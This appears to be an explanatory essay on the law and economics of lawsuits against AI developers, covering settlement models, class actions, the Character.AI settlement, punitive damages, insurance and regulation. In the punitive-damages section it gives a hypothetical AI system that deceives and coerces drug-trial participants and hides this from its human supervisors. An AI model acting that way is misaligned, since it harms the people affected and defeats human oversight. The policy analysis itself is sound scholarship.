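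Higher stakes magnify the effect of any disagreement. If the damages were $50 million and the costs stayed the same, a difference of just over two percentage points would be enough to prevent a settlement. In practice, lawyers spend more on bigger cases, and people who dislike risk become more willing to settle as the stakes rise, so the overall effect is uncertain. Leandra Lederman's study of US tax cases found that cases with more money at stake were more likely to be tried.

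Lawyers are likely to disagree about the strength of suits over chatbots because so much of the law is unsettled. Two competent lawyers could easily differ by 20 percentage points in their estimates of the chance that Section 230 protects a chatbot company. Their estimates should converge once appeals courts start to rule.

The parties may also fail to settle because one of them knows something the other does not. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, modelled this problem, and Shavell gives a numerical example of it. A plaintiff would receive $100,000 if she won, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. She faces one of three kinds of defendant but cannot tell which:

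- 10% of defendants are certain to lose.
- 60% would lose half the time.
- 30% would lose one time in five.

The plaintiff makes a single demand. If she asks for $30,000, every defendant pays. If she asks for $60,000, the 30% of defendants with the best defence refuse and go to trial, but she averages $45,000. If she asks for $110,000, only the defendants who are certain to lose pay, and her average falls to $38,000. She does best by demanding $60,000 and accepting a 30% chance of a trial.

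An AI developer that knows its own test results is in the same position as these defendants. If the results are good, it can show them to the plaintiff and perhaps persuade her to ask for less. Discovery can force it to disclose bad results. Both kinds of disclosure make settlement easier, although each side may still save a legal argument for trial.

### Why tried cases are unrepresentative

In that example, plaintiffs would win 46% of cases if all of them went to trial. But only the defendants with the best defences go to trial, so plaintiffs win 20% of the cases that a court decides.

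George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that tried cases are never a random sample of disputes. In their model, each side estimates, with some error, how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. When the conduct is close to the line, a modest difference between the estimates might lead one side to see a 50% chance of liability and the other 16%. When the claim is nearly hopeless, the same difference produces chances of 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap too small to argue over. The parties therefore settle or drop the clear cases, leaving the close ones for trial.

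Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard, if the parties estimated accurately and had equal amounts at stake. Klerman and Lee, reviewing forty years of research, conclude that the general point about selection has held up much better than this prediction. Joel Waldfogel found win rates close to 50% in types of case where only about a tenth went to trial, and large departures from 50% where trials were common. Waldfogel and Peter Siegelman later tested the model's predictions about trial rates and win rates together, and report in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* that it fitted four of six types of case.

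A Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of state courts found that plaintiffs won about 52% of tort trials in 2005. They won 64% of trials over motor accidents but only 23% of those over medical malpractice. The low figure for malpractice does not mean that most patients' claims are bad. Experts reviewed malpractice files for David Studdert and Michelle Mello and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Only 10% of the claims in which they found an error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others, so the better claims were more likely to end without a trial.

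Doctors also have their reputations to protect, and they usually know more than the patient about what went wrong. In models of litigation, either factor lowers plaintiffs' win rate at trial. Both apply to AI developers. OpenAI knows how it tested its models, and losing one chatbot case could raise the price of settling the others. So if plaintiffs lose most of the early chatbot trials, that will be weak evidence about how strong the settled claims were.

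Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee found hardly any selection of cases for trial in confidential records of contingency-fee cases in New York City. They multiplied the awards at trial by plaintiffs' chance of winning, and the results had almost the same average and spread as the settlements. This is good evidence that settlements can follow expected trial results closely, at least for ordinary claims that lawyers have seen many times.

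### When the merits do not decide

In a 2006 study of 1,452 closed malpractice claims, Studdert, Mello and colleagues also found that payment usually matched merit. Patients received money in 73% of claims where an error had injured them and 28% of claims that involved no error. The average payment was lower for claims without error, about $313,000 compared with $522,000.

Companies sometimes pay to settle bad claims, known as **nuisance suits**. In the left-hand column of the table, the man would lose $100,000 by fighting on, but the company would save money by paying him anything up to $900,000. His threat to continue is a bluff, and a company that realises this can refuse to pay. The bluff works best when a complaint costs little to file and a lot to answer. A company that expects many such claims has reason to refuse them all, even when paying one would be cheaper. Contingency fees also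 discourage these suits, because a lawyer who pays the costs has little reason to take a case the company will probably fight.

**Unequal resources** can also distort the result. In a 1974 article, Galanter distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers, from "one-shotters", such as accident victims. A repeat player can settle the cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones it expects to win. It can also make a suit more expensive by contesting every request for documents. In the example, the lawyer needs an overall chance of winning that is five percentage points higher for each extra $100,000 in costs.

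In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber explain the gap between individuals and companies differently. They assume that individuals vary more than companies in how readily they go to court, so some individual plaintiffs will press weak claims that a company would drop. Results from more than 200,000 federal cases broadly fit their theory.

Some plaintiffs' law firms are also repeat players. Edelson (2026) says it brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and the first such suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. It says it filed seven more in April 2026 for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A firm like this can afford to lose money on one case if the work makes later ones cheaper or stronger.

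**Sympathetic juries** are a worry for companies sued by bereaved parents. But both sides can account for sympathy when they estimate the chance of a verdict for the parents, so it raises the value of the claim without making the model wrong. The malpractice figures also suggest that juries often resist sympathy, since injured patients lose most of their trials.

**Fear of discovery** can raise a settlement above the value of the claim. Suppose a trial would reveal an email that would lead to ten more suits, each costing the company an expected $1.35 million. The company could sensibly pay up to $13.5 million extra to keep the email private. Shavell notes that the victim may not care whether the information comes out. The company's motive for secrecy is partly connected to the merits, because a careless company has more to hide. But a careful one may also pay to protect trade secrets or avoid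 embarrassment.

### Private and social reasons to sue

Even if every settlement matched the merits, people might still bring too many suits or too few. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argues that someone deciding whether to sue ignores both the legal costs the suit imposes on others and its benefits to them, such as preventing future accidents.

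His later work illustrates both problems. Suppose an accident costs the victim $10,000 and nobody could have prevented it. Under strict liability, she will spend $3,000 to recover her loss and the defendant will spend $2,000 on lawyers, although the suit cannot make anyone safer.

Now suppose that each accident costs $1,000 and that a $10 precaution would reduce the risk from 10% to 1%. Nobody will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so the company has no legal reason to take the precaution, and accidents cost $100 for each person at risk. If victims did sue, the company would take the precaution. The total would fall to $70, even after counting $5,000 in legal costs for each remaining accident:

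$10 + 1% × ($1,000 + $5,000) = $70

A chatbot that gives millions of people slightly bad financial advice could cause losses of this second kind. Making the loser pay both sides' legal costs would help these victims if they were sure to win, but it would also encourage wasteful suits of the first kind. Shavell concludes that no simple rule about fees corrects both problems.

### Class actions

A class action lets one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, which makes small claims worth bringing. In federal court, a judge must first certify the class. If the class seeks damages, the judge must find, among other things, that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them.

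Claims about data or copyright can often meet this requirement. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in a California federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Claims of psychiatric injury are much less suitable for class actions because each user had different conversations and a different medical history. Proving that a chatbot harmed one user would not prove that it harmed another.

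Class certification can quickly push a defendant to settle. In July 2025 a judge certified the class of copyright owners suing Anthropic over pirated books, and within six weeks the company agreed to settle. The $1.5 billion settlement was about 2% of the roughly $72 billion it could have owed at the legal maximum.

Companies complain that stakes this high force them to settle weak claims. Posner, by then a federal appeals judge, accepted this argument in 1995 in a case brought by haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 individual trials, but a single class trial might have exposed them to $25 billion in liability. He thought they would settle rather than risk bankruptcy on one jury's verdict, and his court ruled that the case could not proceed as a class action.

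English courts have no general equivalent. Most group claims there cover only people who choose to join, and *Lloyd v Google* made it hard to claim damages for millions of people at once.

### Mass coordination and bellwether trials

Courts usually coordinate large numbers of injury claims, as California has done with the ChatGPT cases. The plaintiffs can then share the cost of investigating the company. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects its four October suits to join the coordinated cases.

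Sharing costs can determine whether a lawyer takes a case. Suppose 30 people have claims like the man's, and $300,000 of each $400,000 budget would pay for experts and documents they all need. If they split that $300,000, each claim costs $110,000 to pursue. The lawyer who would have expected to lose $100,000 on the man's case alone now expects to make $190,000, although the man's claim is no stronger. The lawyer now needs a 5.5% overall chance of winning to break even, down from 20%, so the claim with a 6% chance also becomes worth taking. Coordination therefore makes it worthwhile to bring good claims that were too expensive to pursue alone, but also some weak ones.

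The federal version, called multidistrict litigation, sends similar cases to one judge for everything before trial. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) describes one that combines thousands of claims against social-media companies, including some from state attorneys general.

Bellwether trials can mislead the parties about the value of the remaining cases, because either side can settle a case it expects to lose. In the first Los Angeles case, brought by the young woman known as K.G.M., Snap settled on 20 January 2026. TikTok settled a week later, hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Meta and Google went to trial, and the jury awarded $6 million.

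Multiplying $6 million by the number of pending suits would poorly estimate their total value, because other plaintiffs have different injuries and histories, and an appeals court could still reverse the verdict. Both Meta and YouTube have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

In August, the lawyer for the next two plaintiffs asked for a single joint trial. Meta's lawyer objected that these were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. A joint trial would have saved money, but it might have let a strong case help a weaker one.

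The second Los Angeles trial then ended in settlements, without the verdict that others had been waiting for. Snap announced settlements with two plaintiffs three days after Meta settled, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. A company that expects to lose badly may gain by settling before a verdict, because one large verdict would raise the price of every remaining claim.

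Settling can also attract new claims. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August may have encouraged eight states to sue OpenAI in October.

### The Character.AI settlement

The most prominent chatbot cases to settle so far are those against Character.AI. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Megan Garcia had reached an agreement with the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Dawn reported that the Florida filing called the deal a "mediated settlement in principle", meaning that the parties had agreed on an outline with a mediator's help. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's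 *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the parties did not disclose the settlement terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. Defendants rarely admit liability when they settle, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence of whether the companies thought they were at fault.

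The settlement shows that every party preferred settling to continuing the case, but not why. The companies had lost most of their motion to dismiss and faced discovery, publicity and a grieving mother as the main witness. Garcia still had to prove that the chatbot caused her son's death, and an appeals court might have accepted the free-speech defence.

Even if the settlement figure had been published, outsiders could have used it to judge the strength of the case only roughly. Suppose the man in the earlier example settled for $1 million. With $5 million at stake and the same costs, both sides would gain from that settlement if they agreed that his chance of winning was anywhere between 8% and 28%, a range whose top is more than three times its bottom.

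The settlement is also weak evidence of what changed Character.AI's product, because the company had already announced in October 2025, while the suits were pending, that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. A week after the settlement became public, Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's safety work, according to Duffy. Parties often negotiate such statements, so it is poor evidence of how safe the product is.

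Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasted the two companies with the social-media firms that were then weeks from trial. The contrast weakened when Snap and TikTok settled that same month. Google settled the chatbot claims but took K.G.M.'s social-media case to a verdict.

The main public result of Garcia's suit for other families is Judge Conway's ruling on the motion to dismiss. Their lawyers can cite it, but it does not bind other judges. The amount Garcia received is not public, so the families cannot use it as a guide to their own claims. Authors in the Anthropic case were better informed, because a federal judge must approve a class settlement and its terms are normally public.

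## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes AI developers more careful

Lawsuits compensate people after they are injured, but many advocates of AI liability mainly hope it will prevent injuries. A developer earns the money from a powerful model while other people bear much of the risk, which economists call a negative externality. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, recommends the textbook remedy of making whoever creates a risk pay for the harm. A company that expects to pay will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

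Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm a year, and a filter costing $30 million a year would reduce this to $20 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would install the filter, because its annual costs would fall from $100 million to $50 million, including the filter. If only a quarter of the victims recovered their losses, the developer would not install it, because its costs would rise from $25 million to $35 million. Installing the filter saves money only if the developer pays for more than 37.5% of the harm.

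Many victims will recover nothing. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Other victims cannot prove causation or have lost too little to hire a lawyer, and tort law offers almost nothing for harms such as election interference. Economists usually propose multiplying damages to make up for the victims who recover nothing. If one victim in four recovers, each one who does should receive four times her loss. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this case for punitive damages in 1998, but courts rarely calculate them this way.

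Deterrence also depends on how dangerous a company believes its model is. If ten developers have equally risky models, the one that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to release its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize's value. They see it as a strong reason for safety rules that bind every developer, however risky it thinks its own model is.

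Weil argues that negligence law gives a careful company no financial reason to ask whether it should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

### Harm larger than the company can pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose between three safety regimes for a model that might cause $200 billion in damage. The table shows what each regime would cost the developer and society as a whole under strict liability.

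| Cost of safety regime | Remaining risk | Developer's expected total | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $10m + 1% × $5bn = $60 million | $10m + 1% × $200bn = $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $50m + 0.5% × $5bn = $75 million | $50m + 0.5% × $200bn = $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200m + 0.1% × $5bn = $205 million | $200m + 0.1% × $200bn = $400 million |

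The developer does best with the cheapest safety regime, although society needs the most expensive one. Liability still gives the developer a reason to spend some money on safety, because with no safety regime the risk would be 2% and its expected loss would be $100 million. But after the first $10 million, further spending on safety would cost the developer more than it saved.

Negligence might do better because a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages. If courts treat the $50 million regime as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million instead of $60 million, so it chooses the better regime.

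The threat of a negligence suit gives the developer a reason to take reasonable care only if that care costs less than the $60 million it would expect to lose by being negligent. If courts required the $200 million regime, the developer would rather be negligent. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, but on his own figures it has an incentive to adopt only the $50 million one.

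The developer also has to trust the court to recognise its care. Jurors who have just seen a $200 billion disaster may decide that no careful developer could have caused it. If courts always blame a developer that chose the cheapest regime, the $50 million regime is worth buying only if it gives more than a 60% chance of escaping liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal errors and uncertainty weaken the incentive. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can at least argue for more testing by telling managers that it might save the firm.

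The company's size matters a great deal. With the same risks, a developer worth more than $37.5 billion would choose the $200 million regime even under strict liability. Google's parent company is worth far more than that, so for a firm of its size the problem arises only with much larger disasters. The problem is more serious for a start-up with a powerful model and little money.

Liability can make a company more reckless once it has caused a disaster. Years may pass before a court enters judgment, and a developer that expects the judgment to bankrupt it has little left to lose. It might rush out another dangerous model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". One of his proposals would make a company's directors and officers personally liable for certain catastrophes if they had not hired independent experts to look for the risk.

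### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would deal with insolvency by making the developer pay damages earlier, while it still can. When a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for having risked the catastrophe.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using such a system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

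Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected cost of catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer can expect to owe for the model's ordinary harms, so the first fraction is the plaintiff's share of that total.

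The second fraction increases the award for injuries closely connected to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve her expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP for all the injuries.

Imagine that the system also injured another hundred people through simple dosing errors, again by $100,000 each, and that EP for these errors is 0.2. CT is now $20 million and EA is 0.6:

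Deceived participant: $2 billion × (0.1 / 20) × (1 / 0.6) = $16.7 million

Victim of a dosing error: $2 billion × (0.1 / 20) × (0.2 / 0.6) = $3.3 million

The awards still total $2 billion, but most of the money is now for the deception, which is the behaviour the developer most needs to fix.

N is the hardest figure to estimate. For each route to a catastrophe, Weil suggests that evaluators estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it, then the chance that a capable model would do so. In his example, these chances are 10% and 2%, which multiply to 0.2%. If an expert put the second chance at 0.02% instead, each participant's award would fall from $20 million to $200,000. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate these risks, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. But the jury must still judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have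 seen it at the time.

Courts could not easily adopt the proposal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and $20 million is 200 times the participant's compensation, far above the ratios the Supreme Court usually accepts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil says these damages must be available without malice or recklessness, and suggests sending part of the money to an AI safety fund. A legislature could make both changes but could not override a constitutional limit on the amount.

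The plan also depends on warning shots, meaning smaller failures before a catastrophe. If the developer thought a failure like the drug trial was only 1% likely, the expected cost of a $2 billion award would be $20 million. To restore the full incentive, the award would have to be $200 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the plan fails for catastrophes unlikely to produce such warnings.

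A developer might also eliminate the small harms that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely, for instance by training a model not to deceive people in small ways they would notice. The formula partly guards against this. If the developer halves the number of victims but the risk of catastrophe stays the same, each remaining victim gets twice as much and the total stays at $2 billion. But if it eliminates the small harms completely, nobody can sue and it pays nothing. The developer could also pay the first victims to settle quietly before a court saw the evidence.

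### Liability and the incentive to look for risks

Ramakrishnan's main worry about liability is that it discourages developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. A test that reveals a flaw can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused her injury. It also shows that the developer knew about the danger, which can justify punitive damages. A developer that never runs the test has no such result to hand over in discovery.

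Companies have other reasons to avoid bad news, including their reputations. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same temptation, but the law partly offsets it by requiring testing or disclosure for many dangerous products. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because the leading developers have most of the expertise and information, and the rest of society relies on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

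One possible answer is strict liability, under which a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, so a record of what the company knew should matter less. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures consider strict liability for certain risks. Ramakrishnan now doubts that it would help much. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase the damages, and a company that must pay for any harm it causes has more reason to avoid evidence that it caused the harm.

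Test records can also protect a company. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including tests on users' mental health, and cites its published safety scorecard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) proposes detailed safety documentation modelled partly on nuclear energy and aviation software, and argues that such records can reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. This is convincing for a company that would fix any problem it found, but a company that would release the model even with a problem it could not fix still has a reason not to look for one.

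Hospitals have also had to decide whether to admit mistakes that could lead to lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but admitting mistakes did not cause the large increase in lawsuits that many hospitals feared.

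Legislatures could change developers' incentives directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, and treating this work as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages if a developer harms someone and fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Extra damages would give developers a financial reason to look for incidents, but they would pay them only if a victim sued and won.

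### Insurance

Insurance could make the threat of a lawsuit more immediate. A developer may ignore a judgment that is ten years away, but it has to pay its premium every year. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) points out that car insurers already advise customers on safer driving and give discounts for it. An insurer could similarly charge a developer a lower premium if it tests its models well.

Insurance could also reduce the insolvency problem. If the $5 billion developer bought $35 billion of cover at a price that accurately reflected its risk, it would have $40 billion at stake. The $200 million safety regime would then cost it $240 million in total, compared with $250 million for the middle regime and $410 million for the cheapest. Weil wants legislatures to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under his proposal, a developer without enough cover, or enough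 capital of its own, could not release the model.

According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, the market cannot currently insure extreme catastrophes. Insurers have no stable record of past losses for setting a price, and one disaster could cost more than any single insurer has. If no insurer would sell the policy, Weil's requirement would effectively ban every developer that could not cover the risk itself.

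Many insurers are trying to avoid even ordinary AI risks. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some have excluded certain AI incidents from their policies. *The coverage gap* reports that in January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but he was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that would cause thousands of claims at once. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are poised to exclude some or all uses of AI as policies come up for renewal.

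Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think concern about insuring AI liability is exaggerated. Several kinds of existing policy already cover it without mentioning AI, and they expect specialised cover to grow as cyberattack insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Insurers' reluctance might even help. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that it gives the industry a reason to develop clearer safety standards.

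But a growing insurance market may not make anyone safer. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes standard policies that insurers sell to technology companies without evaluating their models, at prices based on things like revenue, headcount and past claims. Such a policy helps pay victims but weakens deterrence, because the insurer bears the loss and the developer saves nothing by making its model safer. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff see the history of cyber insurance as a warning that liability and insurance can do little for AI safety.

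Mark Geistfeld, who co-leads the American Law Institute's AI project, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone hurt by a chatbot's advice may already have health insurance that covers her hospital bill. Under strict liability the developer would insure against that bill too, and users would pay for the second policy through higher prices. They would be worse off if the extra safety were worth less than the extra insurance costs. His argument is weaker for bystanders, who do not buy the product, and for losses such as pain and grief, which few people insure.

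### Evidence from medicine and consumer products

AI liability is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on safety. Researchers have studied medical malpractice for decades, and their results give little support to the idea that the threat of lawsuits deters carelessness. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found that most detected no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

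Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over careless treatment but their families could. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care when the patient could not sue, and the researchers found no sign that those patients did worse. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit mainly led to unnecessary tests and treatment.

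Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, however, found that preventable hospital injuries became more common in five states after they capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2006. Anaesthesia is another encouraging case. In the 1980s American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on malpractice claims and learned that many patients had been injured because nobody noticed in time that they were not breathing properly. The profession made better monitoring standard, and anaesthesia became much safer. The claims helped by showing doctors what was going wrong, as well as by making mistakes expensive.

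The way doctors respond to lawsuits is an imperfect guide to how AI developers would respond. Most doctors have insurance whose price depends little on their own record, so a lawsuit costs them less than it seems to. A large developer may pay its own losses, and by changing one model it can correct that model's behavior in millions of conversations. However, developers often don't know how to prevent the mistakes they are sued for, whereas doctors usually do.

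Liability sometimes drives useful consumer products off the market. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that American vaccine production recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits in 1986. In another case, patients sued DuPont over faulty jaw implants, although it had supplied only a raw material. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers and patents for new implants fell sharply. Like DuPont, the developer of a general-purpose model supplies a component for other companies' products and cannot foresee every use.

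Fear of harm can also lead to safer designs. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes how the use of CT scanners in the United States grew from about three million scans in 1980 to more than 62 million in 2006. After news in 2009 that some patients had received far too much radiation, manufacturers worked harder to reduce the dose. Customers' worries may have influenced them as much as the lawsuits did.

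Lawsuits can also prompt regulators to act. Conor Dwyer Reynolds found evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls, as they did with General Motors' ignition switches. Ramakrishnan also quotes a summary of studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay. One of those studies concerned fraud, where the victims are often customers or investors who can take their business elsewhere. A 2005 study of pollution by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found almost no loss of reputation beyond the legal penalties. Bystanders injured by an AI system are more like the neighbours of a polluting factory, because they have no business to withdraw.

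Many harms from AI will involve several companies. Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard report empirical results that challenge the assumption that making a group liable deters its members. Sharing a loss can weaken each member's incentive to prevent it. If three companies would split a $60 million loss equally, and one of them could prevent it for $30 million, that company would be spending $30 million to save itself $20 million.

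### Lawsuits or regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, because a regulator can require precautions before anyone gets hurt. They give tort law a "subsidiary" role, in which it fills the gap until Congress acts and supports regulation afterwards. Tort law can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry finds it harder to influence hundreds of courts than one agency. A company that breaks a safety rule has more to fear if its victims can sue as well.

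Weil reverses the order because he thinks regulators know less about advanced models than the companies building them, and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules can require known safety practices, but a company that must pay for every harm has a reason to look for methods no regulator has thought of. He believes only strict liability gives companies this reason, because negligence requires no more than established precautions.

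Weil also concedes that liability has several limits. It does not fund safety research that every company could use, and a court could not realistically hold a developer responsible for publishing work that led its rivals to develop AI faster. A foreign developer may have no assets for a court to seize. Governments are often immune from suits, and their officials care more about politics than about damages. Weil would use subsidies, treaties and some direct regulation for these problems.

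Experts surveyed by the research organisation RAND were pessimistic about most of the 11 kinds of legal and policy measure they assessed. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the survey of 24 American specialists, held in three rounds in January and February 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. By the end, the experts had become more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible.

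The experts favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may work with AI scored worst. This weakens the case for strict regulation, but a measure can score badly because it is politically unlikely, even if it would work. The experts' support for disclosure also strengthens Ramakrishnan's criticism of liability. The study records the opinions a small group held before most of the suits against OpenAI and the recent bills in Congress.

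The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Weil's insurance requirement would stop some models before release, as a licensing requirement would, and he calls it "a bit of a hybrid". The main difference is whether an insurer or a public agency decides that a model is safe enough. Unlike an agency, an insurer loses money if it is wrong, which gives it a reason to judge carefully. But it can lose no more than the policy limit, while an agency can consider the whole harm.

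In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought those capabilities were emerging, and he now considers it urgent to regulate AI before its release.
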